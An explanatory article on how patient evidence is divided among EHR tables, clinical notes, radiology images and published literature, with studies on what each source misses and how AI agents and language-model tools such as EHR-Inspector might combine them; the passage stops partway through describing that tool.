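# How clinical evidence is split across tables, notes, images and literature, and what this means for AI agents

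## Where are the facts about a patient kept, and why in separate places?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record that a hospital or practice keeps on a patient. Part of it is structured data, such as laboratory values, prescriptions and diagnosis codes, stored in fixed fields that a program can query. The rest is free text and images, which are called unstructured because they have no such fields. Doctors also use published research and guidelines, which are kept outside the record. One medical decision can depend on tables, notes, images and literature, and developers now build AI systems to search and combine all four.

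Suppose a 74-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department confused. Her blood sodium is 121 mmol/L, and the normal range starts at about 135. The medication table still lists a thiazide diuretic, a common blood-pressure drug that makes the kidneys pass more salt and water. In the admission note, a doctor has written that, according to her daughter, the patient stopped taking it a month ago. Her chest X-ray shows a mass. The guideline for low sodium limits how fast doctors should raise it. Someone who read only one of these sources could make a different mistake depending on which one they read.

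| Read alone | Contents | Wrong answer a reader could reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory table | Sodium 121 mmol/L | Judge the urgency from the number, without knowing that she is confused |
| Medication table | A thiazide, listed as current | Blame the drug, stop it and wait |
| Admission note | Confusion; thiazide stopped a month ago | Look for infection or dementia, the usual suspects in a confused older person |
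| Chest image | A mass | Refer her for cancer tests and leave the sodium untreated |
| Guideline | Speed limits and a chart of causes | Apply a textbook plan for a common cause, whoever the patient is |

A thiazide stopped a month ago is an unlikely cause of low sodium, though the medication table makes it the most tempting explanation. According to *Pathophysiology of Drug-Induced Hyponatremia*, about 3 in 10 people on steady thiazide treatment develop low sodium, and older women are at particular risk. But the effect wears off within 10 to 14 days of stopping the drug.

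The mass could also explain the low sodium. *The Efficacy of Immunotherapy in Long-Term Survival in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* explains that some cancer cells produce a substance like vasopressin, the hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to water. The retained water dilutes the sodium, a condition called SIADH (the syndrome of inappropriate antidiuretic hormone secretion). SIADH is hard to distinguish from the effect of a thiazide diuretic by laboratory results alone. *Severe Hyponatremia Presenting with Minimal Symptoms* lists the features they share: dilute blood, urine that is too concentrated given how dilute the blood is, and a urine sodium above 40 mEq/L. The diagnostic criteria for SIADH also require that the patient has taken no diuretic for at least a week, so whether doctors can properly make the diagnosis depends on one sentence in a note.

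Treatment cannot wait for that. The British guidance, *Emergency management of severe and moderately severe symptomatic hyponatraemia in adult patients* (Ball, Barth and Levy, 2022), classes any sodium under 125 mmol/L as "profound" and confusion as a moderately severe symptom. It advises doctors to go by the symptoms more than by the number, since some people with profoundly low sodium have no symptoms. A confused patient should get concentrated saline at once, whatever the cause. The aim is to raise sodium by 5 mmol/L in the first hour, and the limit is 10 in the first 24 hours and 8 in each 24 hours after that. For the invented patient, this means about 126 after an hour and no more than 131 after a day. A faster rise risks osmotic demyelination, a form of brain damage in which nerve fibres lose their insulation.

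*Recurrent Acute-on-Chronic Hyponatraemia* (Alhashimi, Tun and Agha, 2026) describes a real patient much like her, a confused woman of 73 whom doctors in Cambridge saw with a sodium of 116. Her prescriber had replaced three 20 mg tablets of the antidepressant fluoxetine with a single 60 mg tablet, but she went on taking three a day. A medication table would have shown the prescribed 60 mg, a third of what she actually took. She may also have taken her son's diuretic, which would not appear in her records. When her low sodium returned after she stopped fluoxetine, a CT scan showed a probable early lung cancer. Her doctors did not consider the cancer the main cause, because that type seldom leads to SIADH. The mass in the invented patient is likewise only a possible cause that someone still has to test.

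### What each source records well and badly

Tables work best for anything an instrument measures. A sodium value comes with a unit, a time and a patient number, so a program can compare it with last year's value or with a million other people's. Diagnosis codes are much less complete. *Diagnostic validity and solute-corrected prevalence for hyponatremia and hypernatremia* (Okada, Yamana and colleagues, 2024) compared the code for low sodium with measured values in 1.8 million Japanese hospital admissions. The code was present in 4.1% of admissions with sodium below 135, and in 23.8% of those with sodium below 125, where the invented patient falls.

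When doctors entered the code for low sodium, sodium measurements confirmed it in 92.5% of admissions. A missing code was almost uninformative, because 22.4% of admissions without the code had low sodium, compared with 23.1% of all admissions. A program that took a missing code to mean that the patient's sodium was not low would therefore be wrong about as often as one that assumed this of every patient.

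Medication tables record what someone prescribed, which may differ from what the patient takes. In *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden*, 39.4% of 327 patients had at least one prescription on their pharmacy list that was no longer current, and 32.4% had a medicine missing from it. This is partly because a doctor who stops a drug records that in the clinic's own system. According to *CancelRx implementation*, the pharmacy historically learned of it by telephone, by fax, from a note on a new prescription or from the patient. In the invented case, the patient stopped the drug herself, so there was no stop order to pass on.

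Notes hold clinical information that is hard to record in structured fields. *Should free-text data in electronic medical records be shared for research?* (Ford, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) compares coded entries from British general practice with text on the same matters. In one example, the code is "Neuropathic pain", while the text describes a shooting pain in the upper right leg at night that disturbs the patient's sleep. General practitioners (GPs) often pick one code to sum up a consultation and put severity, doubt and changing circumstances in the text below it. Some facts are recorded only as text. For example, a new diagnosis may arrive in a hospital specialist's letter, which the practice then files under an administrative code such as "letter from specialist". Mental health records and nurses' handover notes are also largely narrative.

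The drawback is that text is hard to process. Ford and colleagues give the example of a referral that reads "Rev 4 w ?refer pyscho ger", which a program has to interpret, despite the misspelling, as a review in four weeks and a possible referral to old-age psychiatry. A program also can't tell when "earlier today" was without the date of the note. And people writing notes record only what seems worth recording, so when a note doesn't mention something, the omission is as ambiguous as a missing code.

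A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images, looks at an image and writes a short report on it. A program that handles only text receives the report but not the image. The report is one reader's selective account, and how selective it is depends partly on the radiologist's habits. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) distinguishes radiologists who describe every finding, normal or not, from those who list only the abnormalities most likely to matter for the patient's treatment.

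What a radiology report includes also depends on the question the ordering doctor asked. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, asked a radiologist to compare 40 chest X-rays with their reports. Some reports left out fluid around the lungs, emphysema, enlarged hearts, small nodules and breathing tubes that were visible on the images. Most of the omissions were signs of age or routine devices, but some were clinically important. Kim and colleagues point out that radiologists write to answer the doctor's question and may not repeat findings that haven't changed since the last image. Routine brain scan reports also leave out findings. In *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*, readings made for research recorded 459 ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery), while the routine reports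 recorded 272. Roughly 70% of the additional strokes were old ones.

Larger samples give a measure of the gap between report and image for chest X-rays, though an imprecise one. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists re-read images from CheXpert, a research collection of chest X-rays. The original reports left out a finding that at least one of them saw in up to 43.8% of cases, with the highest rate for an enlarged heart. Because only one of the two had to see the finding, this figure includes borderline hearts. In an older comparison, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), expert readers reviewed 1,000 chest X-ray studies. In 239 of them the report was normal and the experts saw an abnormality; in 194 the report described an abnormality and the experts saw none. This suggests that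 much of the difference between report and image comes from doctors disagreeing about faint findings, and re-reading the image does not settle who was right.

The literature describes what happened to other patients, which no single patient's record can do, but it doesn't contain facts about this one. For example, one branch in the British sodium guidance's chart of causes depends on whether the patient is taking a diuretic. A reader who takes that answer from the invented patient's medication table will follow the wrong branch, even though the chart itself is sound.

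The literature is also divided on how fast sodium should be raised. Ball and colleagues grade the evidence behind their own speed limit as low. *Hypotonic Hyponatremia*, an October 2026 review by Garrett, Wagner and colleagues, describes an open dispute over the limit. Some recent observational studies found more deaths among patients whose sodium rose slowly, and one camp now proposes raising it by more than 8 mmol/L in the first day and by up to 15 or 20 over two days. Opponents reply that some of these studies did not define osmotic demyelination clearly. No randomised trial has resolved the dispute. A system that retrieves only one paper could present either side's number as settled.

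### Why the sources are separate

Hospitals and doctors do much of the coding for financial reasons. The Japanese codes that Okada and colleagues tested come from a system the government introduced to standardise hospitals' electronic claims. In the United States, the HITECH Act of 2009 offered providers financial incentives to use EHRs, according to *Natural Language Processing–Enabled and Conventional Data Capture Methods*. Under the "Meaningful use" programme, those payments depended on recording certain items in structured form. Insurers and governments that pay for quality also need entries they can count. None of these arrangements rewards a doctor for coding a sodium of 121 that is already in the laboratory table.

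*A Fully Collaborative, Noteless Electronic Medical Record Designed to Minimize Information Chaos* calls the line between structured and unstructured data "largely arbitrary", a leftover of American regulation. Regulation plausibly explains some details, such as why smoking status got a field and the reason for stopping a drug often did not, but it doesn't explain the whole split. British and Japanese records are divided in much the same way without American law, and doubt about a diagnosis has no natural field in any country.

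Clinicians have their own reasons for writing free text instead of entering codes. In the survey behind *Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, a study of software that suggests codes while a doctor types, over 85% of respondents rated structured recording of problems, medications and allergies as important or very important. Many still preferred free text because it let them capture the nuance of a consultation. They also distrusted the problem list, the coded summary of a patient's conditions, so they neglected it, which made it even less trustworthy. Physicians in *Exploring Physicians’ Dual Perspectives on the Transition From Free Text* felt that the organisation had imposed structured entry on them. When short of time, some clicked through the fields just to get to the next screen. Ford and colleagues also attribute missing codes to poor training and to stigma, since a GP may hesitate to attach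 a permanent label to someone.

Buendia, Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*, ran a commercial program over the coded records of 68,705 British patients. They argue that coded data is more reliable than text because doctors code the diagnoses they are sure of and leave the uncertain ones in text. They work for the company that makes the program, which reads only codes, but the Japanese figures are consistent with their argument, since the codes there were few but mostly right. Buendia and colleagues acknowledge that their program never examined most of the information in the record. This is a problem for a tool that looks for undiagnosed disease, because the doctor of an undiagnosed patient is still unsure and so may have recorded the relevant evidence only in text.

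Images are stored separately for technical reasons. A CT scan can consist of hundreds of large files, which hospitals keep in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS) with its own file format and viewing software. The EHR typically holds the report and a link to the images, so a program with access to the EHR may not have access to the images themselves.

Hospitals also code facts about a patient in several vocabularies. They use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) mainly for billing and statistics, SNOMED CT for clinical detail, and LOINC for naming laboratory tests and other measurements. The invented patient's condition is E87.1 in ICD-10 and 89627008 in SNOMED CT, and the test that revealed it is 2951-2 in LOINC. Translation between the vocabularies is imperfect because they are organized differently. ICD sorts every case into one of a limited set of categories,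 whereas SNOMED CT has hundreds of thousands of linked concepts. Many hospital laboratories also use local test names that someone has to map by hand.

Patients also move between institutions, and each keeps its own record. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* (Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues, 2026) used data from 2010 to 2012 to compare the medication lists of 751 older Dutch patients with those of their GPs and pharmacists. The three lists differed on at least one medicine for 71.9% of the patients, even though each GP practice worked with a regular partner pharmacy. About a third of the discrepancies were medicines that only the patient mentioned.

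Privacy further divides the data available to anyone who builds or tests software. A research team can remove names from a table by deleting columns, but a name can appear anywhere in a letter. Ford and colleagues cite automatic tools that catch between 81% and 99% of the identifying details in text. Many data custodians consider the remainder too risky and refuse to release any text. The 18-member citizens' jury that Ford and colleagues convened favoured sharing medical data for research, but was more cautious about free text than about codes.

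Publishers and medical societies keep the literature outside the patient record, in journals and databases that index papers by topic. Nothing in them refers to a particular patient, so a reader has to make the link between a guideline and a patient's sodium result.

### What a shared format solves

The main technical standard for sharing these scattered records is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which defines a common format for pieces of a health record and a common way to request them over the web. Each piece is a "resource" of a set type. The sodium result becomes an Observation, with a LOINC code, the value 121, the unit and the time. The thiazide becomes a MedicationRequest with a status such as "active" or "stopped". A letter is shared as a DocumentReference, and an ImagingStudy resource lists which images exist and where to fetch them. Without such a standard, a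 developer has to write a new connection for every hospital's database.

FHIR standardises the format in which systems exchange patient data, but the data can still be wrong. If nobody changed the thiazide's status to "stopped", every system that queries the record will receive "active". The admission note still arrives as a block of text that a person or program has to read, and two hospitals can both comply with the standard while using different codes for the same test. FHIR also doesn't grant permission to see records. Buendia and colleagues needed almost a year to settle the legal agreements for a single group of practices, and they describe sharing between professionals in different organisations as still difficult.

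### Language models, agents and the scores they receive

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it can answer questions, summarise and write code. Many current models also accept images. On its own, a model can use only its training and its prompt, which is the text someone gives it with the question. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps before it answers. Each tool call is a request to outside software, such as a database query. The model receives the result along with everything earlier in the exchange, then either makes another call or gives a final answer.

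For the invented patient, an agent might first request recent laboratory values and then the medication table. If it finds a thiazide, it might then search the notes for the drug, open the chest image, and finally look up the guideline. The order matters because a model that stops after the medication table has an explanation that seems complete but is wrong.

*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, makes the same distinction between a model and an agent. Most of the evidence it found comes from public benchmarks, simulated settings and old records, with little from routine care. Researchers usually score the agent's final answer, but they check less consistently whether it picked the right tools or recovered from an error.

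The old records used in this field very often come from MIMIC, a family of public, de-identified datasets from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. MIMIC is split in the way described above. Laboratory values, prescriptions and codes come as tables, discharge summaries and radiology reports come as a separate collection of text, and chest X-rays are another download. A shared patient number links them, so MIMIC is one of the few places where outside researchers can test a system on several sources about the same person. Because MIMIC is used so often, a large share of the results reflects how one hospital's staff code and write.

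Three scores recur in these experiments. F1 suits tasks where the answer is a list. Suppose a patient really takes eight medicines and an agent lists ten, of which six are correct. Precision, the share of listed items that are right, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Recall, the share of right items that made the list, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 60 × 75 / (60 + 75) ≈ 67

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that correctly named only one of a patient's eight medicines would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 12.5%. The plain average would be 56%, but F1 would be 22%. F1 counts every item equally, though, so listing a thiazide that the patient no longer takes lowers the score as much as listing an old tube of skin cream.

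Kim and colleagues predicted which intensive care patients in MIMIC would die within 30 days of discharge. They scored their model by AUROC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.816 using summaries of the discharge notes, 0.843 when the chest X-ray was added, and 0.804 when the radiology report was added instead. That fits what their radiologist found missing from the reports, although the sample was only 1,360 cases from one hospital.

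AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Halving every probability would leave the score unchanged, so researchers also measure calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose a model predicts an 80% risk for 100 patients and 60 of them have the event, a gap of 20 percentage points. It predicts a 10% risk for another 300 patients and 30 of them have the event, a gap of zero. Weighted by the number of patients, the calibration error is 5 points. This average understates the error in the high-risk group, where a doctor is most likely to act on the prediction.

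## How much information appears in only one source?

Researchers have to check which facts appear in both the tables and the text to know what a program loses by reading only one of them. The amount of text doesn't show this, because text can repeat what the tables already contain. A doctor who enters the code for low sodium and also writes "low sodium" in the note has recorded one fact twice. Writers on medical records often claim that 80% of the data in them is unstructured, but even if that were right, it would describe only the volume of text. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, trace the figure to business data.

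### Matching codes with notes

Seinen and colleagues checked this in the records of 1.8 million patients in Dutch general practice, from January 2021 to January 2024. The records contained 132 million coded entries, each for one diagnosis, prescription or measurement. To analyze the text, the researchers ran a program over 96 million notes to extract "concepts", meaning terms from a large medical thesaurus, such as a symptom, a disease or a drug. They excluded concepts that the program marked as denied, in the past or about another person, as in "no fever" or "mother had diabetes", which left 502 million for the comparison.

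Codes and notes often describe the same thing in different words. General practitioners choose from a limited list of codes, so the code may be "Fracture: hand/foot bone" where the text has "closed fracture of hand". To match such pairs, Seinen and colleagues used a language model to turn each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar meanings close together. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, *a* and *b*:

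similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Dividing by the lengths of the two lists means that only their direction affects the result, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The method compares each text concept with every code from the same visit, or from the patient's whole record, and keeps the best match. A visit with two codes and five text concepts needs ten comparisons.

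Seinen and colleagues then had to decide how similar two concepts must be to count as a match. They labelled 1,764 pairs by hand as similar or not and looked for the threshold that best separated the two groups. The best threshold was between 0.55 and 0.65, depending on the sample, and they chose 0.65. This stricter threshold makes codes and notes look somewhat more different than 0.55 would.

| | Whole patient record | Single visit |
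| --- | --- | --- |
| Text concepts with a similar code | 13% | 7% |
| Coded concepts with a similar term in the text | 42% | 25% |

A program reading only the codes would therefore miss most of what the notes contain, and one reading only the notes would miss more than half of the coded entries. Matches are more common across a whole record because a diagnosis coded in March can match a note written in June. Codes and notes overlap most for diagnoses and other conditions. Across whole records, 75% of coded conditions also appeared in the text, while 36% of conditions in the text had a code.

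The balance between text and codes also depends on the illness. Visits for depression produced 11.6 text concepts for every coded event, while visits for type 2 diabetes produced 1.2. The difference comes mainly from the coding, because the amount of text was similar. The median depression visit had 15 text concepts and one coded event, and the median diabetes visit had 12 text concepts and six coded events. Much of diabetes care consists of measurements, which fit into coded fields, unlike a conversation about someone's mood. Only 5% of the text concepts from depression visits had a coded counterpart.

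These percentages depend on how well the software works. If it extracts a concept that the doctor did not mean, that concept will probably have no matching code, which exaggerates the gap. If it misses a diagnosis in a note, that diagnosis may seem to appear only in the codes. The data also come from general practice in one country. The balance between structured data and notes could be very different in an intensive care unit, where measurements are taken constantly.

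A more basic limit is that the method gives every concept the same weight, whether or not it matters for the patient's care. Suppose it processed the record of the invented patient with low sodium, whose note says she stopped her thiazide a month ago. If the program marked the drug as past, the comparison would leave it out. If it didn't, "thiazide" in the note would match "thiazide" in the medication table and count as an overlap, even though the note contradicts the table. Either way, the method would not count the most useful sentence in the note as information found only there.

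### Events with no field to go in

Some facts appear only in text because a form has no fixed field for them. Asperger, Weller and colleagues (*Decoding Complications*, 2026) studied a German registry of 18,069 stroke patients treated by thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through a thin tube inside the blood vessels. Staff at 30 centres record complications during treatment, after 24 hours, at discharge and after 90 days. The registry's form has fixed fields for common complications and a free-text field for others.

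Asperger and colleagues discarded about 2,000 text entries that contained only "yes" or "no", then used GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, to sort the remaining 9,146 into 89 categories. On 300 entries, the model's labels reached an F1 of 96.5 against the consensus of two clinicians. The clinicians saw the model's labels before reaching that consensus, which may have raised the score.

The registry contained 16,359 adverse events other than deaths, counting each complication once per patient at each of the four times. Of these, 54.3% appeared only in free text, 41.2% only in the fixed fields and 4.5% in both. But the form had no field for 7,546 of the 8,891 text-only events. The most common of these was pneumonia, which affected 2,094 patients (11.6% of the registry) and would have been missed in every case by a program that read only the fixed fields.

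For complications that did have a comparable field, the text added 1,345 events to the 6,867 in the fields, an increase of about a fifth. This is a better estimate of what staff leave out when a field is available. The small overlap between text and fields is probably also a result of the form's design. Someone who has already ticked the box for a second stroke has little reason to describe it again in a space meant for other complications, and 94.3% of recurrent strokes were only in the fields. The overlap was much larger for deaths. The text mentioned 1,088 deaths, and for 1,048 of them the structured disability score at the same time point also recorded a death.

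The hospitals could therefore reduce the text-only share by changing the form. Asperger and colleagues suggest adding fields for infections, delirium and seizures, and keeping free text for the rest, since a form with a field for every rare complication would be very long.

### Symptoms and suspected diagnoses

Doctors may not use a field or code even after it is added. Codes exist for most symptoms of long COVID, the lasting illness that some people have after a coronavirus infection. In *A natural language processing pipeline for identifying pediatric long COVID symptoms*, Bunnell, Reedy and colleagues (2025) studied 10,618 young patients at 12 American institutions, half of whom met a code-based definition of long COVID. They searched outpatient notes and diagnosis codes separately for 25 problems, such as fatigue, cough and difficulty at school. They counted a problem from the notes only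 if it appeared in at least two notes written 29 or more days apart.

Most of the 25 problems were more common in the notes than in the codes, but some children had a problem recorded only in the codes. If both sources had recorded a problem in exactly the same children, the correlation between them would have been 1. The highest correlations were about 0.4, for problems such as anxiety, depression and cough, and those for irritability and excessive thirst were close to zero. For many problems, more children appeared in only one source than in both.

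Some of this mismatch comes from the software. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its output and found that 63 of the 222 mentions it had classed as present were wrong. Errors like these lower the correlation even when a doctor has recorded the same symptom in both places. The same label can also mean different things in the two sources. Physical impairment was more common in the codes, and Bunnell and colleagues think many of those codes referred to mobility problems the children had before their infection.

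A fact may also appear only in the text until the doctor is sure enough to code it. *Optimising the use of electronic health records* (Ford, Nicholson and colleagues, 2013), an older British study, followed 6,387 people with a new code for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. In 29% of them, a term for the disease appeared in the text before the code, typically by about a month. Inflammation of the joint lining, an early sign, was coded in 3% of patients and appeared only in the text in another 17%. Many of these terms were in specialists' letters.

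The keyword search behind these figures ignored negation, so "no evidence of synovitis" counted as a case of inflamed joint lining. Ford, Nicholson and colleagues point out that even if half the text-only hits were false, the text would still add this sign for more than 8% of patients. For a tool meant to find the disease early, the missing month could matter more than the final number of codes.

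### Social circumstances

The widest gaps between text and codes are for social circumstances, such as housing, work and whether a patient lives alone. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on notes about patients who had radiotherapy. The notes of 48 patients mentioned an adverse circumstance, such as a lack of transport to the clinic. The models identified 45 of these patients, and diagnosis codes identified one. The sample is small, and it favours the text because it excludes patients whose problems appeared only as codes.

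*Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* (Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger sample of 1,646 patients at a hospital in Nantes. Human readers found at least one social fact in the notes of 98.5% of the patients, while 46 patients (2.8%) had a relevant code. But the study used only notes with a social history section, which excluded about five in six of the notes it started from. It also counted ordinary facts that doctors would seldom try to code, such as being married or having a job. These choices almost guaranteed a figure close to 100%, so it is weak evidence of how often notes in general contain social information.

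The low figure for codes is easier to interpret, and the American and French results are similar. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (2026) gives several reasons for the low figure. Clinicians seldom use the codes for social circumstances, and they may skip screening questionnaires when short of time. Some patients can't use the online forms, and others don't want to disclose trouble with housing or money.

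Nantes had few coded entries, but only 17 of them matched something in the text. Most of the others recorded that the patient lived alone, which can affect whether a hospital sends someone home. A program that read only the social-history sections would have missed this.

Social information can also appear outside a note's social-history section. Bazoge and colleagues examined 400 complete notes on patients with tuberculosis or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Of 665 mentions of social circumstances, 204 were outside that section. Many of these repeated what the section said, but 123 (18.5% of all mentions) did not, so a search limited to the section would have missed the information in them. Most of the 123 came from notes that had no social-history section. The rest were mainly about tobacco, alcohol and drugs, which doctors often put under medical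 history or risk factors.

### Findings that are on the image but not in the report

CT reports, like the chest X-ray reports described earlier, can omit findings that are visible in the images. Mniai, Laletin and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-driven incidental detection of vertebral fractures in cancer patients*, ran fracture-detection software on scans of 1,556 people with advanced cancer at a French hospital. The software flagged 501 patients, and two radiologists confirmed a collapsed vertebra in 436 of them. For 364 of those 436 patients (83.5%), the original report did not mention any such fracture.

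Most of the fractures were mild or moderate, and the mildest have little effect on treatment. The radiologists who wrote the reports were following the patients' cancer. Mniai and colleagues examined only one scan per patient, so some unchanged fractures may well appear in an earlier report. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

The reports left out 10 of the 30 severe fractures. Two specialists judged nine of those 10 suitable for vertebroplasty, in which a doctor injects cement into the broken bone. The patients had no symptoms that suggested a fracture, and the study did not test whether the treatment would have helped them.

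Omission rates vary with the setting and the finding. In *Incidental findings during lung low‐dose computed tomography cancer screening* (2025), which covered Australia and Canada, reports left out 43 of 155 vertebral fractures (27.7%) and 32 of 705 cases of calcium deposits in the heart's arteries (4.7%). Of those 32 cases, 14 were moderate to severe.

A disagreement between software and a radiology report does not mean that the report is incomplete. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (2026) compared the two on 650 scans and found that they differed on the presence, number, size or location of nodules in 84% of scans. A chest radiologist reviewed the differences and agreed with the original report in all but two scans. The automatic comparison alone would have suggested that the reports were missing a lot of information.

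The software that searches the reports can also be wrong. In *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* (2025), one program checked 1,534 heart scans for blood clots in the lungs, and another searched the reports for any mention of them. Radiologists confirmed clots in 22 patients, and the report search had found 10 of these patients. The original readers seemed to have overlooked the other 12, but two of those reports did mention a clot and the search program had missed it. The readers had therefore overlooked 10 of the 22, which is still a high share for a condition that can be fatal.

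Kim and colleagues compared chest X-rays with their written reports using a model that predicted deaths after intensive care. They ranked the same patients by predicted risk, using the discharge notes plus either the X-ray or its report, and measured the distance between the rankings. A distance of 0 means the same order and 0.5 means unrelated orders. Rankings from images and from reports were 0.41 to 0.42 apart. Two rankings that both used images were 0.18 to 0.28 apart, so the model's instability explains only part of the difference. This suggests that the model drew largely different information from the two sources, but it doesn't show which source was right about a given patient.

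### A recorded fact and a changed decision

A fact that appears in only one source may not affect what doctors do. Calcium in the heart's arteries is a sign of a higher risk of heart attack and a reason to consider a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. In *Reporting the Presence of Coronary Artery Calcium in the Final Impression*, Fisher, Vandehei and colleagues (2020) reviewed about 5,000 chest scans from an American military hospital. When calcium was visible, radiologists mentioned it in the body of the report 81.6% of the time, but in the final impression, the short summary that ends a report, only 15.1% of the time.

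Among patients with calcium who were not yet taking a statin, doctors started one for 12.3% of those whose radiology report mentioned the calcium in its final impression, 4.9% of those whose report mentioned it only in the body, and 2.6% of those whose report left it out. The difference between the last two figures could easily be chance. Most of the patients with calcium were already taking a statin, so the finding could not lead to a first prescription for them.

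These figures don't prove that moving a sentence to the summary changes treatment. Radiologists may be more likely to mention calcium in the summary when there is a lot of it, and doctors may be more likely to prescribe for the same reason. The Australian and Canadian screening study supports this explanation, since moderate or severe calcium appeared in the report's conclusion in about 47% of cases, compared with 21% for mild calcium.

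A new fact can also be redundant for one purpose and essential for another. In the German stroke registry, adding complications from the free text slightly improved predictions of patients' condition after 90 days. Asperger and colleagues found that this improvement almost disappeared once the model included the severity of stroke symptoms at discharge. But a note about pneumonia could be the most important entry in the record for a doctor deciding whether a patient needs antibiotics.

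Likewise, the sentence about the thiazide in the invented patient's note makes no difference to her emergency treatment, but her doctors need it to work out why her sodium is low.

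## What happens when the sources disagree?

A patient's notes and tables can seem to disagree for four reasons, and in three of them both sources may be right. These examples are invented:

| Kind of disagreement | Note | Table | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction | "No heparin overnight" | Heparin given at 02:00 | Finding out what the nurse on duty did |
| Absence from one source | Rash on the left arm | No entry about skin | Whether staff normally enter rashes in the table |
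| Different dates | Monday: on dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat | Tuesday: dobutamine stopped | The time of each entry |
| Different levels of interpretation | "Hypotensive overnight" | Systolic pressures of 102, 88 and 91 | What counts as low blood pressure for this patient |

Doctors often use "hypotensive" for a systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers) below 90 mmHg. Only one of the three readings in the table is that low. A program that requires just one low reading would treat the table as supporting the note, while one that requires most readings to be low would report a conflict. Neither would account for the fact that 102 is already a steep drop for someone whose usual pressure is 160.

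Missing entries are just as hard to interpret. *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, found that the notes left out nearly a third of the discussion that could directly affect a patient's care, including diagnoses and plans for tests.

Many apparent conflicts come from differences in names and dates. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared 27,552 mentions of medicines in outpatient notes with the patients' structured medication histories. Only 16.7% had an entry with the same standardised name at the same visit. Also accepting entries with the same ingredient or broad drug class raised this to 54.9%, and including entries up to 30 days before or after the note raised it to 90.2%.

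The looser matching can also hide real conflicts. If a doctor switches a patient from one blood-pressure drug to another and the table still lists the old one, matching by class would count the two records as agreeing. The list of mentions was also imperfect, because a language model had proposed most of them. Reviewers could confirm only 582 of a random 1,000 as valid mentions of a medicine.

### How often the tables fail to support a note

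*Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 105 hospital notes with 14 tables from the same database. Its dataset, EHR-ReasonCon, contains 8,042 "entities", which are words in a note that refer to something a table can hold, such as a drug, a laboratory test or a symptom. Eight annotators labelled them using rules the researchers developed with three doctors and a records technician.

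For each entity, the annotators first worked out the date of the event, including from phrases like "3 days after surgery". They then searched the tables for matching rows. They skipped the patient's earlier history and any future plans because the tables cover only the current admission. If a note mentioned a "Chem-7", a standard panel of blood tests, they checked all seven results.

Some checks required medical knowledge. The tables supported "anemia on admission" if the patient's haemoglobin was in the anaemic range at any point from the day before admission to the day after. If a note described no fever on days 3 to 5 and a fever on day 6, the annotators had to check the temperatures on all four days. They could also use common sense, for example by accepting "finger" in a table as a match for "hand" in a note.

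An entity was labelled "consistent" only if every detail matched, and "inconsistent" if any detail conflicted or no row supported it. Two annotators labelled each note separately and then resolved their differences. They gave the same label to 88.8% of the entities that both marked, so some labels were matters of judgement.

The tables did not support 2,195 of the entities, or 27%. The share was 42% in discharge summaries, 16% in physicians' daily notes and 17% in nursing notes. For 48.7% of the inconsistent entities, the tables had no matching record, so the notes could still be correct. For the other 51.3%, about 14% of all entities, a record existed but at least one detail differed. Half of the differing details were times, and 30.5% were values such as a dose or a laboratory result. By a rough calculation, the note and the table gave different values for about 5% of all entities, and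 the "inconsistent" label doesn't show which was right.

Discharge summaries probably do worst because a doctor writes them at the end of the stay and has to reconstruct all of it. Of the details that differed in these summaries, 54.1% were times. The database may also be partly responsible, because its bedside observations come from intensive care, so there may have been no table for events on an ordinary ward.

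The database is MIMIC-III, an older release with admissions from 2001 to 2012. Kwon and colleagues chose it because the newer MIMIC-IV has no physicians' daily notes or nursing notes, and its curators removed the dates from the notes it includes. Record software and writing habits have changed since 2012, so the 27% is a poor guide to how often notes and tables disagree in a hospital today.

*EHRCon* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset by much the same team, covers simpler cases. The team labelled 4,101 entities in 105 MIMIC-III notes, mainly by checking whether a number or event in the note also appeared in the tables. This works for "WBC 10.0" (a white blood cell count), but not for "anemia", which appears in the laboratory table only as a haemoglobin value.

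### A program that does the checking

Kwon and colleagues also built EHR-Inspector, a program that uses a language model to do the annotators' work in four steps:

1. The model splits the note into segments, each on one topic. It also collects reference dates from the whole note, such as the date of surgery, so that it can date "postoperative day 3" in any segment.
2. It extracts the entities from each segment. The database has more than 14,000 possible items, too many for one prompt. The model therefore starts with the items that this patient has in the tables, then looks for others by working down from 13 broad groups.
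3. It classes each entity as past, active or planned, and keeps only the active ones.
4. It queries the tables with the search tools that the annotators used, and labels each entity consistent or inconsistent.

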